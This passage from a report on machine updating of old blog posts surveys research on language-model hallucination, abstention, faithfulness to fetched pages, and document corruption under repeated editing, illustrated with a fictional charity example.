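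Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Sufficient Context*, using models that have since been superseded. They called a set of documents sufficient if it contained enough information for a plausible answer to the question. A page about the Fund's summer picnic is relevant to the staff question but insufficient. Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* makes the same general point that relevance alone is the wrong thing to measure.

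The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort questions by whether the accompanying documents were sufficient to answer them. They had first checked it on 115 examples labeled by people, where it matched the human labels 93% of the time. They compared how several models answered with and without documents, on questions about changing facts and questions that required combining several facts.

Documents improved the models' answers overall but made them less willing to abstain. Without documents, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of questions, and with them on 18.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, while GPT-4o's barely moved, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this fall is what one would want, because the documents often contained the answer. The results for the 115 labeled examples separate the two situations:

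| Model | Wrong answers, sufficient documents | Wrong answers, insufficient documents | Abstentions, insufficient documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |

Only 52 of the examples had insufficient documents, and the researchers chose them to be hard, so the exact percentages don't mean much. The jump for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is still striking. A model that rarely misreads a page containing the answer may often invent one when the page lacks it, and a test that uses only pages with answers would miss this.

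When software updates a post that has someone else's name on it, it seems better for the software to abstain whenever the documents are insufficient. Joren and colleagues considered this rule too crude, because on their larger question sets the leading models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly, mostly from what they had learned in training. That objection is weaker for updates, because even a correct number from memory has no source that an editor can check, and it may be years out of date.

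The definition of sufficiency deliberately includes documents that contain a wrong answer, so a directory that wrongly lists 20 staff would pass. A sufficiency test can stop a model from inventing missing information, but the software still has to check whether the source is reliable.

Adding examples of abstention also wasn't enough to teach a model to abstain. Joren and colleagues retrained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 questions, replacing a fifth of the answers with "I don't know". On one test, its abstention rate fell from 11.8% to about 2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%. A version retrained without those replacements never abstained. Rewards for abstaining may work better than examples, but the two studies used different models and tasks.

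### When memory and a page disagree

A model may also have the right page and fail to use it. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented events from 2030 to 2035, including elections, typhoons and a World Cup. Real news makes a poor long-term test because newer models soon learn it in training. Fictional future events avoid that problem, and they needn't contradict anything the model has already learned.

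When several retrieval methods supplied Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, with relevant facts about these events, it answered only 17.09% of questions correctly on average and abstained on 72.53%. So some models abstain too often, which is the opposite of the problem in *Sufficient Context*. In an update, this would leave Tolland's name in place even though the software had found the page announcing Feld. That does less harm than an invented director, but it would give readers of the log the false impression that no newer information existed.

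Direct contradictions are harder still. Zheng and colleagues also retrained the same model on false facts that clash with widely repeated ones, such as the UK being part of Oceania. The model then answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts correctly. Retraining differs from showing a model a page, but the result suggests why an update about a famous subject might fail. A change of country affects many other facts, from geography to which football tournaments a team can enter, and the model has learned all of those connections from the old fact.

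The Fund presents a different risk. The model probably learned little about it in training, and some of that may come from the 2019 post itself. If so, when the model generates the claim that the Fund has 14 staff, it is repeating the old sentence, but the match looks like independent support. The software should require a fetched page and ignore the model's matching output.

### Errors about dates

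A model's knowledge of a particular subject may end long before its training cutoff, the single date developers usually give for the end of its knowledge. A model with a cutoff in early 2026 may have had no training data about the Fund from after 2019, yet its statement that Tolland "is" the director will look as current as one about a head of state.

A model also has no access to today's date unless the software supplies it. Otherwise, it has to infer the date from its training text. The inferred date will probably be too early, because people keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the training text has little about the last months before the cutoff. In December 2026, the model might search for "Pellam Lamp Fund staff 2025" or treat a page about March 2026 as a forecast. Joren and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving their automatic judge a date to assume for each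 question. Update software should do the same at every step, from writing queries to checking the final text.

A model that knows today's date can still present an old event as new. Suppose a fetched news story from 2023 says that the Fund "has just appointed" Jonas Feld. If the model copies that phrase into the December 2026 update, it will present a three-year-old appointment as news, even though the source supports every word. The old post can cause the same error, because "last year" in a 2019 post still means 2018 after the publisher changes the date at the top.

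The simplest defense is to give the model each page with its publication date and have it write the year of an event instead of "recently", "now" or "last year". A sentence like "Jonas Feld became director in 2023" will still be true when somebody republishes the post again. If the page has no reliable date, the model should leave out when the event happened.

### How often current models abstain

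Models have improved quickly on tests that penalize guessing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers business, law, health, software and other subjects. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining doesn't lower it. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. By autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54, even though the new version of the test left out questions that had become too easy.

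The same test reports a hallucination rate, meaning the share of a model's responses that are wrong among all those that aren't correct. This is the more useful number for an update, because it shows what a model tends to do when it doesn't have the answer. Current models differ enormously on it. Combining the published scores gives approximate results for two of the best:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
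|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model tested, but it isn't necessarily the best one for updating old posts. When it didn't give the correct answer, it usually gave a wrong one, whereas Gemini 4 Carbon usually abstained. If these rates carried over to 400 old posts, each with one claim that the model can't get right, Claude Fable 5.1 would add about 275 errors and Gemini 4 Carbon about 44.

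The model with the lowest hallucination rate is not necessarily the best choice for updating old posts. In an earlier 2026 ranking from Artificial Analysis, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. A program that always abstained would score 0% but never update anything, so publishers should look at accuracy and hallucination rate together. GPT-5.5, for example, had the highest accuracy in the spring of 2026, at 57%, but its net score of 20 on Artificial Analysis' test implies that about 86% of its remaining responses were wrong answers rather than abstentions.

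These results come from a test of recall, so they don't show how the same models behave when given a few fetched pages. Error rates for updates could be higher if supplying documents still makes models less likely to abstain, as it did in 2024, or much lower if the pages contain the answers. A publisher can find out with a small trial. For *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on his own biography because he could recognize every mistake. A charity or local newspaper could do the same with its own history, ideally including some questions for which the supplied pages mention the right people but don't contain the answer.

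## Measured error rates in summaries and in answers written from fetched pages

Measured error rates for text that models write from supplied or fetched pages run from under 1% to over 50%. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers count.

### What a rate counts

The error rate of Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers at the top of its search results, depends on whether one counts individual claims or whole answers. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 atomic claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. But 58.1% of the Overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. A reviewer who has to approve or reject whole posts will see an error rate closer to the second figure.

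The errors also cluster. An Overview contained about 13 claims on average. If every claim had the same 11% chance of failing, about 78% of answers that long would contain at least one failure. Instead, many Overviews had no failed claims, while 64 had no supported ones. This is mildly good news for publishers, because a few terrible updates are probably easier to spot than single errors scattered across an archive.

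It matters just as much whether a rate measures faithfulness to a source or factual accuracy. The University of Hong Kong (HKU) scored models separately on the two, with a higher score meaning better control of hallucination. OpenAI's o3 scored 100 for faithfulness and 49 for factual accuracy, so a buyer who saw only the first score would think it almost never makes things up. GPT-5 in its thinking mode also scored 100 for faithfulness, but 72 for factual accuracy. For an update, the faithfulness score is relevant to how a model uses a fetched page, and the factual accuracy score to what it adds from memory.

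### Summaries of a single text

The simplest test is to give a model one text to summarize and check the summary for anything the text doesn't support. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has run a well-known ranking of this kind since 2023. It tells each model to summarize an article using only the information in it, without inferring anything. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, then scores the summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of summaries below 0.5, so a summary with one invented date counts the same as one with five if both score below that threshold.

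When a model declines to summarize an article, that article doesn't count toward its hallucination rate, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarized. In an August 2025 copy of the original ranking on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open software, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had a hallucination rate of 1.1% but had summarized only 89.5% of the articles.

By then the original ranking barely separated the best models. The top five had error rates between 0.6% and 0.9%, and with about 1,000 articles, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point amounts to one summary. In late 2025 Vectara switched to a new set of more than 7,700 articles on subjects including law, medicine and finance. About half are technically complex, and some run to 32,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000 words).

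Rates were much higher on the new set. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had a rate of 3.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, reached 13.6%. Both the articles and the prompt had changed, so the higher rates don't show that models had become worse. Rates were higher for longer articles and for more complex ones. A system that reads the Fund's 60-page annual report is therefore more likely to misstate something than one that reads a short news item.

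Surprisingly, a small, cheap model beat much stronger ones, perhaps because models trained to reason draw conclusions from what they read, which Vectara's prompt forbids. If so, some of the failures may be correct deductions. A publisher may still not want them, because an editor who checks the cited page won't find them stated there.

Those models are now at least a generation old. OpenAI's launch post for the newer GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI changed both numbers the same afternoon, to 2% and 9.4%, and later changed the metric again. The first correction lowered both rates by similar amounts but raised the apparent improvement from about two thirds to almost four fifths. OpenAI said it made the fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available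 model's performance. A developer's own rate is comparable with Vectara's only if both use the same texts and the same definition of hallucination.

### Which additions count as errors

People often disagree about whether an addition to a summary is an error. An older distinction separates intrinsic errors, which contradict the source, from extrinsic errors, which add something it doesn't contain. FaithBench, a human-annotated collection of difficult summaries, adds the labels "questionable" and "benign" for gray areas where people may disagree.

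Suppose a fetched page reads: "Jonas Feld, who previously worked in Nairobi, became director of the Pellam Lamp Fund in 2023." A summary might then contain any of these sentences:

| Label | Meaning | Sentence in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Contradicts the source | "Feld became director in 2021." |
| Extrinsic | Adds information without support | "Feld, a former teacher, became director in 2023." |
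| Benign | Goes beyond the source, but is sensible and harmless | "Feld previously worked in Kenya." |
| Questionable | Reasonable readers could disagree | "Feld has been director since 2023." |

The correct "2016" in the summary of the London mayoral election would probably also be benign. The questionable sentence is the most important kind to check in a machine update. "Has been director since 2023" implies that Feld still has the job, but a page written in 2023 doesn't show that. Updates are meant to describe the present, so they will tend to contain many sentences like this, and strict and lenient graders will give them very different error rates.

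Human annotations can also improve automatic grading. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) presents FaithJudge, a method in which a language model grades a new output using examples whose hallucinations people have already marked. It covers summaries, answers to questions and text written from structured data. For a summary, the examples are other models' summaries of the same article, which show where models tend to make mistakes. This suits a ranking that uses a fixed set of articles, but it helps less with an update, because nobody has marked other models' mistakes about a newly fetched page.

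### Findings that grow in the retelling

A summary can mislead without adding a name, date or number if it states a conclusion more broadly than the research justifies. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) checked for this error by comparing 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. One example is turning a past-tense finding about the participants into a present-tense claim about people in general. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human writers.

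In the 2019 post about the Fund, the sentence "A randomised trial found that children with lamps read for longer in the evening" could easily become "Solar lamps help children to read for longer". The new sentence is shorter and sounds more current, but it turns a result about one group of children into a claim about children in general. A reviewer who compares only names and numbers will miss this change.

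Telling the model to be careful may not help. Peters and Chin-Yee found that models were about twice as likely to overgeneralize when asked to avoid inaccuracies as when simply asked for a summary. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones in their tests, though the comparison ended with models from early 2025. A more specific instruction might work better, such as to keep the tense of each finding and say whom the researchers studied.

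### The audit of Google's AI Overviews

In a summary test, the software is given the right source. To answer a question from the web, it must choose several pages and combine them, which is closer to updating an old post. Google says that its AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might" because they draw on retrieved pages.

To test this, Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending US queries between March 13 and April 21, 2026. An Overview appeared for 13.7% of all queries and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Another company's model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the Overviews into atomic claims, compared each claim with the text of all the pages the Overview cited (typically about eight), and gave the claim one of five labels. Two people rechecked a sample of 100 labels, and their final judgments matched 98.

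| Label | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*, as a cited page states |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m.; a cited page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024; one cited page gives 2023 and another 2024 |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon; the cited pages describe a loop around it without entering orbit |
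| Omitted | 7.0% | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for Coachella 2026; no cited page mentions AXS |

The last three labels make up the 11.0%. For 4.1% of claims, the cited pages contradicted the claim or disagreed about it, and for the other 7.0% the researchers found nothing in the text they could retrieve. Half of the Overviews had support for at least 93% of their claims, but 2.7% had support for fewer than half.

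In the Oscars example, the finishing time came from the previous year's ceremony, yet the claim counted as supported. Carrying an old fact into a new year is one of the most likely mistakes in a machine update, and an audit that uses this rule can miss it. For updates, it would be safer to treat such a claim as unsupported unless the source gives the same year.

In other respects 11% is probably too high, because Xu and colleagues did not collect the social media and video pages that some Overviews cited. Of the claims they labeled incorrect or omitted, 59.9% came from Overviews that cited at least one such page. If the missing pages supported all of those claims, which is very unlikely, the overall rate would fall to about 5.3%.

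Some cited pages also changed before the researchers' crawler reached them. In the climate category, the cited pages supported only 48.2% of claims, mainly because Google had used live weather data and the forecasts on those pages had since changed. Because the 5.3% figure can include claims that were right when Google made them, it is not quite the floor that Xu and colleagues take it to be. Changing forecasts can't explain much of the total, however, because the climate category had only 128 Overviews. At the average number of claims per Overview, all its failures together would account for less than one percentage point.

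School closures caused similar trouble in the jobs and education category. Once the researchers set aside queries about things that change by the hour, 18 of the 19 categories had support rates between 85.9% and 94.8%. The subject of a query seems to matter less than how fast the answer changes. Update software can avoid this measurement problem by saving a copy of each page when it uses the page to write an update. Otherwise a reviewer may open a staff page a week later, find ten names where the model reported nine, and wrongly conclude that the model invented the number.

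Xu and colleagues conclude that the credibility of cited sources is largely independent of whether they support the claims, which fits some of their results by topic. Overviews about science cited the most credible sites on average, while those about health and politics cited sites of roughly average credibility but had a higher share of supported claims. A model can misreport a Reuters article as easily as a blog post, so a publisher who restricts an updater to trusted sites still has to check what it writes.

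The sites that Google's AI Overviews cited were more credible on average than the whole first page of search results, but slightly less credible than the first three results. Nearly 30% of the cited domains didn't appear on the first page. These comparisons cover only sites that had a credibility score, which excludes many company sites and probably most small charities.

### Medical questions

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker support for statements in Overviews about health. In September 2026 the researchers sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. The researchers could check about half of the 24,060 statements in these Overviews against a cited page, and a program called HallOumi judged that the pages supported only 47.1% of the statements that could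 be checked.

HallOumi marked more statements as unsupported than did the people who checked a sample of its verdicts. After correcting for this, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

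Google cited no sources in 17.6% of its Overviews for high-risk questions, where a mistake could do more harm, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions. Question length partly explains this pattern, which was weaker among shorter questions.

A language model also graded the Overviews against the physicians' criteria. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available accuracy points and lost the rest mostly by leaving out something the physicians expected. Only 11% of the lost points were for stating something wrong. On a general test for factual errors, 93.4% of the Overviews passed.

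More specific tests gave a worse result. For 2,065 of the Overviews, physicians had named in advance at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid. Of these Overviews, 22.2% made such a claim, as did 28% of the Overviews that had passed the general test. An editor could similarly list the likely mistakes before reading an update. For the Fund, the list might include the directory's figure of 20 staff and any suggestion that Feld was already director in 2019.

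There was almost no correlation (0.01) between whether the cited pages supported an Overview's statements and the Overview's combined score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews without citations did about as well as those with them. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that this may be because the web pages are outdated, or because Gemini, the model behind Overviews, relies more on its training than on the pages. Gemini may also write the answer first and find citations for it afterwards.

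If a model adds citations after writing the text, an editor who follows a link to check a new sentence may be reading a page that the model didn't use to write it. The lack of a correlation probably wouldn't hold for the Fund, though, because a model can often be right about head injuries from its training alone, but not about a small charity's staff.

### Questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on news questions for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

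Some of the mistakes were the kind a machine update is meant to correct. ChatGPT, for example, still named Francis as pope after his death. A pope's election is covered so widely that a shortage of pages can't have been the reason.

The BBC had already run a smaller test on its own, in which 51% of answers had significant problems. The results were better in the BBC's part of the later study, less than a year afterwards, but journalists still judged that 37% of answers had significant problems.

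### Why the rates differ

The two studies of Google's AI Overviews were done about five months apart. One found 11% of claims unsupported, while the other estimated that 43% of cited statements were unsupported. To explain the difference, Agnoli and colleagues point to their harder questions and different checker. Their questions averaged 44 words, whereas most of the trending queries that produced an Overview had five words or fewer.

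Question difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason. In the medical study, support fell only from 52.2% for the simplest questions to 46.3% for the most complex. The medical subject is an even less likely explanation, because health had the highest support rate, 94.8%, of any category in the audit by Xu and colleagues.

The difference in methods probably accounts for much of the gap. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that an Overview cited, even if the support was vague. Agnoli and colleagues checked a statement against the citations attached to it. This stricter rule is closer to what a reader does, since few people will search eight pages for a fact that the linked page doesn't contain.

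The statements in the medical study were longer too. Dividing the length of the Overviews by the number of statements gives about 41 words per statement, which is enough for several atomic claims. If a statement contains three claims and each has an 11% chance of being unsupported, at least one will be unsupported about 30% of the time. By this rough calculation, statement length accounts for more than half of the gap between 11% and 43%, before considering any differences between the models or the questions.

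The measured error rate also depends on the checker. Agnoli and colleagues mention another, non-academic evaluation of Overviews that used HallOumi and found 67% of statements supported. The 33% that lacked support is three times the rate in the larger audit.

The EBU and BBC found problems in 45% of answers, while 58.1% of Overviews had at least one unsupported claim. The EBU and BBC rate was lower even though their graders looked for missing context and confusion of opinion with fact as well as false statements. This is probably in part because the journalists counted only problems they considered significant. They might not have counted an unsupported claim about who sells concert tickets.

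### Whether newer models do better

Newer models give more correct answers, but the evidence that they stick more closely to a supplied text is weaker. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports separate results for answering from memory, answering with web search and keeping to a given document:

| Model | From memory | With web search | Keeping to a given document |
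|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro was far better than GPT-5 at answering from memory, but no better at keeping to a document. Search also narrowed the gap between models, with Claude 4.5 Opus gaining more than 40 points. The three tests use different questions and standards, so the lower scores in the last column don't mean a model would do better without a document.

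Vectara's ranking shows no steady improvement either, because Gemini 3 Pro had about four times the hallucination rate of the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The fall in OpenAI's reported rate for GPT-6 Astra and the results of the BBC's second round are more encouraging. But the medical study tested Overviews in September 2026, so weak support for cited statements is a problem in newer models too.

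### From these tests to an old post

None of these studies tested models on updating old posts, a task with its own sources of error. The closest is the audit by Xu and colleagues, because Overviews combine several fetched pages into a few short statements, much as a dated note would. If a publisher added a note with three atomic claims to each of 400 old posts, and the claims failed as often as those in the audit, about 118 notes would contain at least one unsupported claim at 11% per claim, and about 60 would at 5.3%.

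Clustering would lower both numbers, since some notes would contain several of the failures. Adjusting for the choice of queries would raise them, because trending subjects have plenty of recent pages, while many old posts are about things that few people have written about since. The calculation also leaves out notes that accurately repeat a wrong page, such as a page that lists the Fund as having 20 staff. Some unsupported claims will be true, so there could be fewer false notes than unsupported ones.

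Vectara's rates are most useful for the step where the software has already found the right page and the model only has to condense it. They don't cover errors that arise when the software picks the wrong page or two pages conflict. The EBU and BBC rates apply best to posts about politics and current events, especially those that name people in office. Peters and Chin-Yee's results apply to any post that describes research, even when an update fetches nothing, because a model can overgeneralize from the sentence already in the post.

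The chance that a post contains an error depends on its length as well as the model's error rate. A rewritten post might restate 60 atomic claims, most of them correct in the original. Even if the model got only 1% of them wrong, the new version would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one error.

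## How editing damages passages that were correct

A machine update can introduce errors into sentences unrelated to the news it adds. The risk depends mainly on whether the model rewrites the whole post or only the parts that need to change.

### Why untouched sentences change

In a full rewrite, the model generates even unchanged sentences by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, because it has no separate operation for copying. The original text in its input provides strong evidence for each choice. Models copy well, but even rare errors accumulate over a long post.

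Models also tend to improve text that nobody asked them to improve, so many changes are probably not slips of this kind. The clearest evidence comes from computer code. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short programs and asked models to fix them. One program needed only a single changed line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Its version and the one-line fix passed the same tests.

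Zhu and colleagues then added a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible". The average score for needless changes fell from 0.195 to 0.131, where 0.1 means that a model needlessly changed roughly a tenth of the program, and the models fixed slightly more bugs. A publisher has little to lose by adding a similar instruction, though two thirds of the unnecessary editing remained in this test.

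Models also change prose substantially when told to make only minimal edits. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. Under that instruction, the models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns than the students had. When the students revised their own essays, these proportions typically changed by less than 5%.

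One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which is close to the opposite. It also dropped "perhaps". The models had also received an expert's comments on each essay, so some of their changes may have been attempts to follow that advice, though that is a weaker excuse for reversing the comparison.

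In a targeted edit, the model returns only a replacement for one sentence, and ordinary software inserts it and copies everything else exactly. The model therefore can't damage the rest of the post, but it can still damage the sentence it replaces. *Reviser* (2026), which presents a model that edits by moving a cursor through the text, includes a warning that small, targeted changes can alter a text's meaning or attribution.

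A narrow edit can also leave the post inconsistent. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) changed one fact in each of 122 test cases built from artificial research papers, then checked whether models updated the other sentences that depended on it. In one case a collection shrank from 215 documents to 80, so the description "neither tiny nor sprawling" no longer fitted. Models almost always updated repeated numbers, but the best system, Claude Opus, succeeded on indirect descriptions like this one 70.5% of the time, and the worst 14.8%. Claude Opus was rewriting the full paper, so a full rewrite doesn't solve the problem either. Having it plan its changes first lowered its score to 55.5%.

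Suppose the post about the Pellam Lamp Fund also said that its staff "fill two minibuses". An edit that changes the staff count from 14 to nine should address that statement too. A dated note avoids the problem because both old statements remain true of 2019.

### Twenty edits to the same document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures what happens when a model edits the same document repeatedly. Its test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles, music notation, fiction and Python code. It has 310 work environments, each with a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks and some related files that the tasks don't require.

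Laban and colleagues tested models on edits that a second instruction can reverse, so they didn't need experts to write the correct result of every edit, as a test like this normally would. For example, a model splits a charity's ledger into a separate file for each type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original. Each model made ten such round trips, or 20 interactions, each starting from the document it had produced in the previous one.

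After each round trip, a program written for that kind of document extracted the document's contents and compared them with the original. The resulting reconstruction score is shown here out of 100. For a recipe, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
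|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

All 19 models damaged the documents. The average loss was about 50% overall and 25% for the top three models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart at the end, so a quick trial wouldn't have shown which was safer for repeated use. Laban and colleagues called a model ready for a kind of document if it still scored at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard for 11 of the 52 kinds. Most models met it only for Python.

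Editing did more damage to longer documents. In a separate test on five kinds of document, GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. The gap was only seven points after the first round trip.

Irrelevant files also did more harm as interactions accumulated. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 points after 20. Update software creates a similar distraction if it gives the model eight fetched pages when only one contains the answer.

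All four models that Laban and colleagues tested with tools for reading files, writing files and running code did worse than they did without them, and GPT 5.4's final score fell from 71.5 to 68.3. These tools let a model change one line and leave the rest alone, but the models often wrote files out themselves instead of changing them with code, which lost much of that advantage. A publisher therefore shouldn't assume that an agent with editing tools makes targeted edits.

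The type of damage changed as models improved. Missing content accounted for 70–73% of the loss in the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22–27% in the two Claude 4.6 models, where most of the damage was content that was still there but wrong. Wrong content is worse for a reviewer, who may notice three missing paragraphs but not one changed number.

### How the losses add up

If a model loses 25% of a document's content over 20 edits and keeps the same share *r* at each edit, then *r*²⁰ = 0.75, so *r* ≈ 0.986. This is a loss of about 1.4% per edit.

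The top three models lost about 2.5% per edit in the first round trip and less later on. When Laban and colleagues ran GPT 5.4 for 100 edits, it still scored 58.7, whereas a steady loss of 1.4% per edit would have left only about 24% of the document intact.

Part of the slowdown may come from the test itself, because most documents had fewer than ten editing tasks and the later rounds repeated earlier ones. Repeating a task does much less damage than switching between tasks. GPT 5.4 finished at 87.1 when it repeated a single task for all ten round trips, and at 66.9 when it cycled through different tasks on the same documents. An old post that needs a different update each year is more like the varied case.

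For every model, round trips that lost at least ten points caused 80% or more of the total loss, while many others did almost no damage, so 1.4% does not describe a typical edit. In the first round trip, 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 13.9% of GPT 5.4's lost at least ten points. If those rates applied to an archive of 400 posts, one round trip would badly damage about 26 posts with Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 56 with GPT 5.4. A reviewer who read only ten of the 400 could easily miss all the damaged posts.

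### One reviewed update is a different task

Most publishers won't update a post 20 times in a row without anyone reading it. DELEGATE-52 also uses deliberately demanding edits, such as reorganizing a whole document or converting every amount to another currency. Replacing a director's name should be much easier. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published in May 2026 after the researchers' paper attracted attention, describes the benchmark as a stress test and diagnostic tool. It also points out that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checks and specialized software, which the experiment's simple tool setup lacked.

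The test measures only complete round trips, so it can't show how much damage a single edit does. It also doesn't involve searching for new facts, and it deliberately excludes edits with many acceptable results, such as "improve the writing style", which is close to the instruction for Unstale's Balanced level.

The scores may be too high for prose, though, because a program that compares ingredients or ledger entries would not detect a missing "I think". Laban and colleagues also found that documents resembling ordinary prose did somewhat worse than repetitive, structured ones, although they tested this only with GPT 5.2.

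The newest models in the test date from early 2026, and today's are probably better. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. But neither the paper nor Microsoft's follow-up includes results for the current generation, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains.

In *The Hidden Corruption Tax of AI Delegation*, Danjou argues for checking models' work with the automatic tests that programmers already run on one another's code. That makes sense for Python, where a damaged program often fails to run. Such tests are less useful for blog posts, because a post still reads well after an edit damages an opinion in it.

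### Quotations and numbers

A rewrite can stay close to the original overall and still lose important details. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports on 91,953 machine rewrites of research abstracts. They stayed close to the originals on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, but lost some of the numbers and capitalized terms. A high overall similarity score is therefore weak evidence that an updated post is accurate.

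Quotations seem particularly vulnerable. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) used a small open model built for rewriting to edit passages based on US government texts, with instructions to keep every fact, number, name and quotation unchanged. The model kept at least 97% of the numbers and names but reworded 67–78% of the quotations. With only 18 quotations, that percentage is rough, and a stronger model might follow the instructions better. Still, 13 of the 18 were statements by named people.

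A reworded quotation is an error even if it means the same thing, because readers expect the words inside quotation marks to be the speaker's own. Suppose the 2019 post had quoted Tolland as saying "We may need more staff next year." A model that changes this to "We will need to hire more staff" makes her sound certain about something she left open. Software can prevent this by replacing each quotation with a placeholder before the post goes to the model and restoring the quotation afterwards.

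An edit can make a dated statement wrong without changing any digits. For example, "As of 2019 it has 14 staff" might become "Since 2019 it has had 14 staff", which means that the staff number hasn't changed in seven years. A program that compares numbers would find nothing wrong, because both versions contain 2019 and 14.

### Hedges

Writers use words like "may", "probably" and "suggests" to show how sure they are. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models preserve that degree of certainty. In one example, a radiology report gives lung disease as one possible explanation for an X-ray finding, but Qwen3's paraphrase presents it as the cause.

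Belem and colleagues had five models paraphrase single-sentence scientific findings. They then used another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge which version sounded more certain. Its judgments matched the consensus of human readers better than the average reader's did. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases changed the level of certainty.

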